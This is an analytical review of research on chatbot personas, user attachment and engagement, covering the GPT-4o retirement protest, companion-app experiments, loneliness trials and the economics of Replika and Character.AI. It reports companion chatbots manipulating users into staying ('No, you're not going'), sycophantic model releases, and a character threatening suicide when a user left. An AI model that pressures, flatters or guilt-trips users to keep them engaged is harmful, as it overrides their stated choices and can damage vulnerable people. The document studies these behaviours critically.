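Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the #Keep4o hashtag from nine days in August 2025. About 13% described dependence on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and 27% described attachment to it as a companion. Attachment appeared alone in 309 posts, practical dependence alone in 99, and both in 93. Nearly half of the posts about practical dependence also expressed attachment, so the two were often hard to separate even for the people who felt them.

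Many users also objected to losing the choice. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Lai argues that losing the choice turned private complaints into a collective protest about users' rights, but the data show only that the two kinds of language tended to appear together. The posts came from just 381 accounts, and people often exaggerate in public, so the proportions probably don't apply to everyone who used the model.

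These findings may not carry over to other languages either. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found attachment in 78.4% of Japanese posts about the change and 38.2% of English ones. The English figure is well above Lai's 27%, so the method of sorting posts also matters.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models, disputes the protesters' claim that the newer ones had lost their empathy. It suggests reading the protest as grief over a lost attachment instead of a rational judgement about ability. That reading seems too strong for the people whose work had suffered. Users had spent months learning GPT-4o's habits and building prompts around them, and a replacement that scores better on tests can still disrupt a routine. Their complaint passes the task test, but they mostly needed a stable tool and some notice before it changed, which a firm could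 offer with any persona.

The low use of GPT-4o after its return, 0.1% of users, is evidence on the choice test, but it is less decisive than it first looks. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts that share at about 100,000 people by assuming 100 million daily users. The same share of the 900 million weekly users reported in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) would be 900,000. Only subscribers could select the old model, so if 5% of users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option. Even so, the great majority of subscribers did without GPT-4o, though a few wanted it badly.

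Neither the posts nor the usage figures can settle the outcome test. People grieve for things they lose whether or not those things were good for them. A psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that isolated or neurodivergent users might benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot, and that losing it could feel like losing a friend. "Attachment" may be too strong a word. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a review of 12 studies found meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots but did not find that these amounted to true psychological attachment or addiction.

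The protest probably reflected both need and attachment, and attachment was probably more common among people who posted. The distinction made little difference to OpenAI, because either kind of user might cancel a subscription, and both would have raised the return rate while they stayed.

### What the firms promise, and whether it binds them

OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement" and explains it in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The company says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it says this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". The same announcement introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

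This is a reasonable defence against the charge of maximising screen time. It's a weaker defence against concerns about persona, because people also return to a chatbot that flatters them, as HH's test results suggest. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction has a similar weakness, because someone who has grown fond of a character over six months may also look very satisfied.

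Returning often to a useful tool can also leave people lonelier. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The longer break left people less lonely (p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after they had gone back to using AI. They also spent more time with others, partly because they asked people for help with things they would have given to a chatbot. For 84% of them, productivity was the most frequent use. The trial compared loneliness and social contact, not everything users gained from the tool, so it doesn't show that they were worse off overall. But it does make daily return poor evidence of benefit on its own. An earlier study by OpenAI and MIT had found the worst average outcomes among the heaviest users.

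The firms also address engagement in their rules for how models should behave. OpenAI's rules are called the Model Spec, and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic likewise says it doesn't want them to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest.

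OpenAI's clause is loose because the company decides which time is beneficial, and because a chatbot can bring people back every day without keeping them long. The Spec also covers only the model, not the whole product, so it doesn't govern every decision about memory or other features. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, and it has published tests of how well they do. Those tests can detect a flattering answer but can't show why the company preferred one version to another.

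OpenAI's record so far is mixed. It released HH in April 2025 even though the Spec already barred models from flattering users, as Fortune pointed out at the time. Afterwards the company promised to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results look good. It then shipped the less agreeable GPT-5 and eventually retired GPT-4o over loud objections. GPT-5 is the better evidence of restraint, because the company kept it as the default when users complained, whereas few people still chose GPT-4o by the time it was retired. The October target for daily users and the December call for more user signals are evidence against restraint.

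A newer version of ChatGPT for teenagers shows that OpenAI can limit the persona. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, reports that the company bars this version, launched in August 2026, from suggesting that it has personal feelings for the user. Elgan takes this as an admission that OpenAI knowingly serves harmful features to adults. That doesn't quite follow, because adults might reasonably choose a character that a 13-year-old shouldn't have. A stricter design also doesn't guarantee a safe product. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that the child-safety group Common Sense Media gave the product that label in October after it failed in five key areas.

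The most convincing sign that a company is bound by these promises would be its refusal to release a version because of its persona, even though users returned to it more often. Companies normally keep such decisions private, but that may change because 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention in June 2026 (Tech Times, *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe*, 2026).

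## Experiments on human-like and clinging chatbots

Each new version of ChatGPT changed both the model's tone and its abilities, so its history doesn't show how much of its users' loyalty came from its persona. Experiments can keep the model the same and change only how it talks. Some of the most striking results are about what happens when a user tries to leave.

### Saying goodbye to a companion app

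*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, by De Freitas and two co-authors, found that users said goodbye before closing the chatbot in 12% to 23% of conversations across three sets of chat records, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. When a user says goodbye instead of just closing the window, the app can send one more reply.

The researchers collected replies to goodbyes from six popular companion apps. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of a short chat, and after four exchanges the researchers sent a stock goodbye. They did this 200 times per app, and two of them read every reply for signs of emotional pressure to stay. They found it in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI, 13.5% from Chai and none from Flourish, a wellness product. The average was 31% across all six apps, or 37% without Flourish.

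They sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics and tested five of them on people. The table combines results from the audit and two of the experiments.

| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Messages the user then sent | Intent to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | | | 0.23 | 46 |
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
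| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Coercive restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as before | 3% | | |

(The shares add up to 107%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.)

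The three experiments involved more than 3,300 American adults in all. In the first, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie, chose a goodbye from a list and received one of the replies. They could then stop or carry on for up to ten minutes. All five tactics made people write more and stay longer. The promise of "one more thing" worked best, and the paper's headline figure of "up to 14×" refers to its effect on the number of messages. That multiple is so large partly because few people write anything after a plain goodbye. The promise also increased time in the chat from 16 seconds to 98.

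Participants also rated how the reply had made them feel. Curiosity accounted for much of the effect of "one more thing". Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after every tactic, but not why they stayed longer, which fits short, irritated answers such as "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Enjoyment and guilt did not explain the effects. This evidence is weaker because the researchers randomised the replies but not the feelings. However, a second experiment with 1,160 people supports it. The "one more thing" line raised curiosity by at least 15 points out of 100 and did not change enjoyment. It worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

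This fails the choice test fairly clearly. The users had said they wanted to leave, and in a sample of 250 conversations where people kept writing, 75% repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite about it. The curiosity hook is a harder case, since most people would also ask a friend what the "one more thing" was. It seems to matter whether the chatbot had anything worth hearing.

In the third experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye exchange from an invented app and rated the company. The needy and coercive lines raised people's intent to quit the app and to criticise it to others. Intent to criticise rose from 35 out of 100 to 62 for the needy line and 67 for the coercive one. "One more thing", the tactic that held people longest, raised neither intention, though these were predictions about an app people had never used. Concern for its reputation may stop a firm from begging customers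 to stay, but it won't keep the firm from using this subtler hook.

The researchers leave open whether the firms intended any of this, and their evidence is mixed. A firm that had tuned its goodbyes for profit would presumably use the curiosity hook most, yet needy and coercive lines turned up about twice as often. That looks more like a model imitating melodramatic fiction than deliberate tuning. Chai, which had openly trained its chatbot to prolong conversations, also had the lowest rate of the five. But Flourish's record suggests that a firm can avoid these replies if it wants to, so the other firms at least tolerate them.

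### Hooks that somebody had to design

A language model can produce clingy text without its developer intending it, but adding a price list to an app is the developer's decision. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) audited the whole design of five companion apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. In November 2025, they signed up for each app, paid for a subscription and then cancelled it, recording the screen and annotating what they saw.

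The study counted 276 dark patterns, meaning interface designs that benefit the company at the user's expense. Of these, 87 involved missing, late or misleading information, 100 involved how the app presented choices (for example, a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny X), and 89 fitted neither group. The study also recorded 171 instances of human-like design, more than a third of which gave the character inner states such as emotions or hunger.

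Three of the apps have levels for the user's "relationship" with a character, and reaching a new level unlocks features such as more intimacy. Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency for turning on notifications. Even if the customer is buying a persona, a conversation doesn't need a points system, so these features fail the task test unless the user came to play a game.

Rauh and colleagues define a dark pattern by its effect, regardless of the designer's intent. Still, the points and rewards are decent evidence that the companies want more use, because somebody had to decide what to reward. The totals are less useful for ranking the apps, because annotators have more to count in an app with more screens, and they disagreed on 12% of the items in the miscellaneous group.

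The researchers also told each character they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's answer included "Wait, please don't go!", while HiWaifu's character walked away, with a slight attempt to make them feel guilty. The researchers sent only one such message per app, so the replies illustrate the farewell audit but add little to it.

Chen and Hiniker (2026) describe what this is like over months in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. They interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot between the ages of 18 and 25, and 13 of them shared parts of their chats. One woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved him and would not accept her answer. One man wanted to leave an app called Kindroid but went back because its characters could wave and move their mouths. These accounts are relevant to the choice test because the users describe wanting one thing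 and doing another. The study can't show how common this is, since it had only 16 volunteers, many of them from online forums.

Chat transcripts are also weak evidence of intent here. In the worst case, a character on Character.AI threatened suicide when the user tried to break up with it. A user had created the character, based on a mentally ill man from a book, so the company hosted the threat but probably didn't plan it. Six of the 16 people had their relationship with a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. One told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, and it asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. The persona he had set up may have shaped that answer as much as anything OpenAI did.

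Many users still value these relationships. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults with AI partners, most participants thought the relationship had been good for their wellbeing. One said her companion helped her keep taking her medication. These are self-reports, and people who like a product may overrate its benefits, but a critic who relies on interviews about clinging should also give weight to interviews about comfort.

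### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested persona over a longer period and with much finer control. The researchers trained a "steering vector", a set of numbers added to the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it seek a relationship with the user. Adding the vector made the model joke, claim feelings and experiences, and confide in people. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers could set the strength anywhere from −1 to +1, and participants couldn't easily override it by telling the chatbot to behave differently.

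Researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five strengths. Participants talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or British politics, with or without a memory of earlier chats. In a second trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

On 100-point scales, people rated the warm versions 7 points more engaging and 5 points more likeable than the cold ones. The gap in engagement ratings shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones more. Even so, by the end, people who had talked to a warm version were about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship. A single conversation had no such effect a month later.

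Separation distress, measured as sadness when conversations ended, was also 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose over the month in every group and faster with the warm versions, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Meanwhile, the feeling of being understood declined.

When Kirk and colleagues looked at individuals, they found that about 45% came to like and want the chatbot more. Another 23% wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependence. Warmth raised the share of people in this second group by about four percentage points. The share was about nine points higher among people who had a warm version and also talked about personal matters than among people with neither.

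The warm versions lifted people's mood slightly after each chat. After four weeks, though, warmth had made no detectable difference to emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social contact). Talking about personal matters left people very slightly worse off emotionally than talking about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

People in this trial found the warm and cold versions equally helpful, so the warmth was unnecessary by the task test. Some warmth was welcome by the choice test, because people liked a moderately warm version (+0.5) better than a cold or gushing one. The outcome test is inconclusive, as the warm versions left people neither better nor worse off on average. But among people who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version at the end, 16% felt worse for it, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings.

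The preference for moderate warmth suggests that users don't always want a more human-like chatbot. It also fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people didn't enjoy extra flattery. But the setting people liked best, +0.5, also produced the most attachment and the most demand for future companionship, so a firm that chose the tone its users preferred would produce these effects too.

Firms seem to be moving towards that setting. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model matched a setting of about +0.3. These scores don't explain the rise, but training on users' ratings could, because ratings of single conversations don't measure whether people later tire of warmth.

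### Why the heaviest users fare worst

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a trial and also studied ordinary ChatGPT use. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional content, and surveyed users through a pop-up on the website. Of the 4,076 people who answered, 1,743 were among the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode. These heavy users were slightly more likely than other users to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did. A small number of users produced a large share of the emotional conversations.

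In the trial, 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Phang and colleagues reported that voice users did better once the analysis adjusted for time spent. That adjustment is risky because a voice may itself change how long people talk. In the revised summary, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report no significant effect of voice or topic on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. With nine combinations and about 109 people in each, the trial could easily have missed small effects.

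In the trial's best-known result, people who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, whichever version they had. The researchers randomised the voice and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk, so this result doesn't show that heavier use made people worse off. Suppose the chatbot has no effect on anyone, and lonely people talk to it for 30 minutes a day while everyone else talks for 5. At the end of the month the heavy users will be lonelier than the others, just as they were at the start. Adjusting for loneliness on the first day helps, but it doesn't account for someone whose relationship ends in the second week and who turns to the chatbot because of it.

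Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots, and chatbot use may also make people lonelier. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. On a broad measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use social chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't predict later connection. On a single question about emotional isolation, however, more chatbot use did predict more loneliness.

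So the OpenAI and MIT trial provides only a correlation for the outcome test, and its comparison of voices found no difference. The trial is not evidence about intent, but it is evidence about what OpenAI knew. By April 2025, the month of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI's own researchers had linked heavy use with signs of dependence.

In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik randomly assigned French adults to two groups. They asked one group to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other carried on as usual. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the study included 12,365 people and that the chatbot group found the conversations pleasant. But that group also became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, ate more meals alone and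 spent less time with friends and family.

This is strong evidence on the outcome test, and it is consistent with the smaller trial in which people who gave up AI assistants became less lonely. But the participants were following instructions, and people who seek out a chatbot may get more from it. The trial also compared personal AI conversations with none, so we can't tell from it whether a colder chatbot would have done less harm.

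### Evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness

The main evidence of benefit comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), which has the same lead researcher as the farewell experiments. Its experiments varied the chatbot's manner. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a deliberately useless chatbot had no effect on loneliness, and a helpful one without empathy reduced it a little. After a single 15-minute conversation, a friendly, empathetic and upbeat chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. People who talked to this chatbot every day for a week also felt better.

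On the outcome test, this result favours more persona, and the comparison between versions makes it hard to attribute the result simply to having something to do. De Freitas and colleagues limit their claim to relief from "momentary feelings of loneliness" over a day and a week, as quoted in the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

A two-week experiment with 296 first-semester university students was less encouraging. Each day, one group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, another talked to a supportive chatbot and a third wrote one sentence in a journal (UBC News, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Loneliness fell by about 9% in the group that texted a student and by about 2% in each of the other two (The Star, *Lonely?*, 2026).

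Differences in timescale and in what the chatbot replaces may explain why these results seem to conflict. A chatbot can cheer someone up tonight without helping them over a month, which is roughly what Kirk and colleagues found. A student surrounded by other new students also gives up much more by talking to software than someone who would otherwise talk to nobody. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. That fits this explanation, but a pilot can't rule out other causes unless it includes a similar group who didn't use the chatbot.

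A chatbot may also help without becoming a companion. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) describes a randomised trial with British and American adults whose relationships had ended. One group had a single session with a chatbot that helped them rethink their beliefs about the breakup, and the other group only answered questionnaires. In the main comparison, a week later, the session had reduced distress. The chatbot didn't need to remember users or give them a reason to come back, so it comes close to a minimal-agency design. Some of the benefit may have come from putting the breakup into words, which people could also do in a journal.

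## Replika and Character.AI, two products built on attachment

Experiments can show that a warm or clinging chatbot keeps people talking, but not whether the talking makes money. Replika and Character.AI, two of the best-known companion apps, tested this for years. Replika charged a fairly small group of attached users a substantial fee, while Character.AI let millions of people talk for free and filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

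### Replika's paywall around romance

Luka, a San Francisco company, launched Replika in 2017 as a chatbot friend that learned about its user. In early 2023, a subscription of $69.99 a year let users make the character a romantic partner and exchange erotic messages with it. Free users sometimes received blurred pictures that they had to pay to see. Luka let people grow fond of a character for free, then charged for what they wanted next. It told Reuters that year that it had 2 million users and that 250,000 of them paid. One in eight is a very high share for an app with a free version.

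Replika used OpenAI's GPT-3 before moving to its own models. OpenAI's rules forbade sexual content, so a company that sold romance had a commercial reason to leave, though cost and control could also explain the move.

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Soon after, Luka removed erotic chat for everyone. Many users wrote that their partner had turned cold overnight, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention services. In late March, Luka restored the feature, but only for people who had joined before February.

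Those were the customers most likely to cancel, so the partial restoration looks like a firm protecting its subscription income. The firm could also have been trying to be fair to people who had paid for something and lost it. The protest is decent evidence on the choice test, because many of these users had bought the feature knowing what it was. Like the protest over GPT-4o, it provides little evidence on the outcome test.

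The Italian authority fined Luka €5 million in 2025 for processing data without a proper legal basis and failing to check users' ages. If all 250,000 subscribers paid the annual price, the fine equaled roughly a third of a year's subscription income. Luka could still sell adults a product built on attachment, because the fine was for how it handled data.

### Character.AI's rise and its lawsuits

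Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the De Freitas who led the farewell experiments) left Google and founded Character.AI in 2021. According to Contrary Research, its early chatbots included travel planners, language tutors and coding instructors. The service instead became popular for chatbots that imitated celebrities and fictional characters, many of which users had made. In March 2023, investors put in $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion.

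Sacra, a firm that estimates private companies' finances, reports that the platform had 20 million monthly users in early 2024, who spent an average of 75 minutes a day on it. The bankruptcy papers list 12 million monthly users and 120 minutes. The total time spent per day is almost the same in both cases, so perhaps the light users left and the heavy ones stayed, or perhaps the company changed how it calculated the average. Traffic data quoted by Sherwood News suggest much lighter use of the website, at 26 visits a month and 18 minutes a visit, or about 15 minutes a day. People who use the phone app may well talk for longer. Still, the company had a reason to prefer the larger figure, because it was selling advertising and later itself.

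In August 2024 both founders returned to Google, which also licensed Character.AI's technology. The Wall Street Journal put the price at about $2.7 billion. Character.AI then stopped developing its own large models, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*.

Two months later, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She claimed that a manipulative, human-like chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, according to *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026). Other families also sued. In early 2026 the company agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, so no jury decided whether the persona had caused the harm.

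Starting in October 2025, Character.AI restricted and then ended open-ended chat for users under 18, who could still create stories and videos. Kentucky's Attorney General sued anyway in January 2026, and the full complaint became public in October. It accuses the company of exposing minors to sexual content and encouraging self-harm, and it quotes the company's marketing line, "Characters are good at pretending to be real". That line is better evidence of the company's intentions than a chat transcript, because it shows that Character.AI knew it was selling a convincing persona. According to Jones, Kentucky also accuses the company of using children's emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealing this.

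### What the bankruptcy accounts contain

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The next day its chief executive, Colin Adams, gave the court a sworn declaration about its finances. Adams comes from the company's proposed financial adviser and replaced a chief executive who had left for Disney, so he had little need to defend the old strategy. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) describes the company's income most fully. The figures for computing costs come from 404 Media's reporting on the same declaration, relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

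The table combines these figures with Sacra's estimate of income for July 2025. The amounts per user are income divided by monthly users, using 20 million users for 2024 and 2025 and 12 million for 2026.

| Period | Computing per month | Income per month | Computing per user | Income per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $13.8m | $0.6m (January, subscriptions only) | 69¢ | 3¢ |
| 2025 | $10m | $2.5m (July, estimate) | 50¢ | 13¢ |
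| January–August 2026 | $7m | $5.3m (August) | 58¢ | 44¢ |

The company spent more on computing alone than it earned throughout this period. In its best month, August 2026, it earned $5.3 million and was still losing $8–9 million a month.

The company tried to close the gap. It launched in-app advertising in mid-2025 and added in-app purchases in early 2026. Monthly ad income rose from $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026. The company also cut staff, rented cheaper chips and replaced its own models with adapted open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Users noticed the change, and one told 404 Media that the new model felt "lobotomized" and tended to narrate the action without joining in the dialogue. Computing costs had led the company to weaken the persona, as the simple economic model of the firm would predict, but nobody had asked whether users were better off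 with a weaker one.

### Why it failed

Adams publicly blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). In his sworn account, he said more bluntly that "at all times, Character has struggled with profitability".

The lawsuits can't explain most of Character.AI's losses. In August the company lost $8–9 million on income of $5.3 million, which implies costs of about $14 million. Computing averaged $7 million a month that year and staff about $2.5 million, which leaves $4–5 million for lawyers, marketing and everything else. Even if that whole remainder had been legal costs, the company would still have lost about $4 million a month without them. Insurers also reimbursed some of the settlements (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*). The company conceded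 that the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems, according to Koebler (2026) in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*.

Litigation seems to have mattered more by deterring new funding. In *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*, Rijo (2026) reports that the company's banker said lawsuits and regulation deterred bidders. Character.AI had $59.4 million when it filed, enough for about seven months at its current losses. Filing with that much left suggests that the board had stopped expecting a rescue. Koebler argues that the large AI companies have similar costs but can keep raising cash or, like Google and Meta, fund chatbots with their other advertising income.

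The limits on minors are a weaker explanation. Monthly income roughly doubled between July 2025 and August 2026, the period in which the company shut minors out. It might have grown faster with them, but teenagers without credit cards also cost money to serve. The limits also don't easily account for a drop from 20 million users to 12 million. According to Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, state attorneys general put minors at 2.1 million of 21 million American accounts, though children who lied about their age would make the true share higher. Adults also had reasons to leave, including the ads, the new content filters and the duller model.

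Weak pricing explains much of the gap between Character.AI's income and its costs. In December 2024 the company had about 139,000 subscribers, or 0.7% of its users, each paying $9.99 a month. Its subscription income of $2.8 million in August 2026 implies about 280,000 subscribers at that price, or 2.3% of a smaller user base. To cover its costs that month with the same advertising income, Character.AI would have needed about 1.1 million subscribers, or 9% of its users, before deducting the app stores' share.

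Replika's rate of one paying user in eight would have been enough for Character.AI. But Replika's customers had come for a partner, while many of Character.AI's users were young people who had come for free entertainment, so a better paywall might not have persuaded them to pay. Character.AI's high computing bill and low income were part of the same problem, because it gave away a service that cost more to run the longer people used it.

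### Whether other companion apps do better

PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reports that companion apps earned $150 million on phones in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as in the same quarter of 2023.

Replika's 2023 figures work out at up to 73 cents per user per month, well above Character.AI's best month. The figure for active users may be higher, because the 2 million probably included people who had stopped using the app. Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* also gives Replika a higher income per user than Character.AI. It puts the income of Chai, the app that openly trained its chatbot for engagement, at about $40 million a year from more than 10 million users, or at most 33 cents per user per month. Chai earned more than twice as much per user as Character.AI did in mid-2025, but less than Character.AI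 did a year later. Chai's advantage was probably lower costs, since it ran smaller and cheaper models.

These figures suggest that how a firm charges affects what it gains from attachment, though they don't show that Replika or Chai makes a profit. A flat subscription brings in no extra revenue for a third hour of conversation, so Replika benefits from users who care enough to renew. Advertising revenue rises roughly with the hours users spend. Neither arrangement makes the persona harmless, and in the farewell audit Replika's characters pressed users to stay slightly more often than Character.AI's did.

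### Who paid for the heavy use

Before it sold ads, Character.AI had no obvious reason to want longer conversations from either free users or subscribers. In the terms of the small model, c was larger than k, so a firm funded by its customers should have made its characters less absorbing or charged more for them.

Advertising narrowed the gap but did not close it. Sacra cites more than a billion queries a day. At that volume and 2026 costs, the company spent about 23 cents on computing per thousand queries, nearly three times the 8 cents it earned from advertising. These averages include some fixed costs, so an extra message may have cost less.

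Investment made up for Character.AI's low revenue. At a $1 billion valuation with 20 million monthly users, the company was worth $50 per user, while each user brought in about $1.50 a year. A company that expects to raise money on those terms can afford to lose a little on every conversation, and it has good reason to show that people talk for more than an hour a day. Computing cost about $166 million in 2024, more than the entire 2023 funding round. The Google deal presumably covered much of the rest, and if the reported $2.7 billion is right, some early shareholders made a lot of money from a product that never covered its costs.

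This is evidence about incentives, and it doesn't show that Character.AI's engineers tuned the characters to keep people talking. The bankruptcy papers contain nothing like Chai's published experiments, and a product can also draw a big audience simply because people like it. The accounts do show that losing money on heavy use won't necessarily stop a firm from encouraging it, since Character.AI lost money this way for at least two and a half years.

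The price fell sharply at the auction in December 2026. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company's own statement, names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a new company backed by an investment fund, as the winning bidder for the app. The offer of over $32 million comes to about $2.70 per monthly user. Cash makes up $24.7 million of the offer, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a licence to some of the technology for another $20 million.

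The sale still needs a judge's approval, and a hearing is set for 7 and 8 December. Forty-two state attorneys general have objected to the transfer of users' chat histories. Character.AI replies that the buyer will run the app, that adults will keep their characters and past conversations, and that no accounts of users under 18 will be transferred.

The new owner may find attachment more profitable than the old one did. Sacra reports that an improvement in January 2026 halved the cost of each token. If monthly computing costs fell by half again, to $3.5 million, and monthly income held at $5.3 million, a small staff could run the app at a profit. Each extra hour of conversation might then bring in more advertising revenue than it cost, which would give the owner a reason to prolong conversations that didn't depend on investors.

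## Memory and unprompted messages as ways of keeping users

Character.AI's stored conversations matter to the company's buyer because users can find another chatbot in minutes, but it won't have their past conversations. Memory makes it harder for users to leave, and unprompted messages can bring back people who have stopped using the product.

### How a chatbot remembers

A language model doesn't normally change as a result of a conversation, so the product has to keep notes. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, describe the usual method. Software picks out facts, such as "the user is vegetarian", and saves them as short pieces of text. ChatGPT may do this after each message, and Claude at the end of a session. In the simplest design, the product then places all the saved text in front of the user's next question:

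prompt = saved facts + new question

A product can also save summaries of whole conversations, or search a larger store and retrieve only what looks relevant. In each case, the model receives the user's history as text in the prompt. A vegetarian gets suitable recipes without having to ask, but in the simplest design the note about diet is also in the prompt when the user asks about tax.

Firms can also make money from what users tell a chatbot. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta would use conversations with its AI to target ads, so someone who asked about a family vacation might see hotel ads in their feed. Meta said the ads would not appear in the conversations themselves.

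### A better rival and a year of stored context

Suppose Maya has used one chatbot for a year, and it has notes on her clients, her son's nut allergy and the way she formats reports. A rival chatbot at the same price gives better answers, which are worth an extra $5 a month to her, but it has none of these notes. She puts the nuisance of explaining everything again at $24 in the first month, halving each month after that.

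| Month | Gain from better answers | Cost of lost context | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 | $24 | −$19 |
| 2 | $5 | $12 | −$26 |
| 3 | $5 | $6 | −$27 |
| 4 | $5 | $3 | −$25 |
| 9 | $5 | $0.09 | −$2.91 |
| 10 | $5 | $0.05 | $2.05 |

If Maya switches, she breaks even only in the tenth month, so she may reasonably stay if she expects a third chatbot to overtake both by then. The context she would lose, worth about $48 in total, is a *switching cost*, which is what a user loses in money, time, data or attachment by moving to a rival. If she plans a year ahead, her current chatbot can be almost $4 a month worse than the rival without losing her.

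Maya would lose $48 of context only if the memory had been useful, so this cost isn't a trick in itself. But it weakens the link between the firm's income and the value she gets (s in the small model), so a good memory can help a firm keep her even if its product is more irritating.

If Maya could move notes holding three quarters of her context, the cost would start at $6 and she would break even in the second month. Because the notes are text, she could ask the old chatbot to list them and paste the list into the new one. A newcomer has more reason than an established firm to make this easy. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, recommends that firms give users accessible tools to review, restrict, export and delete their data.

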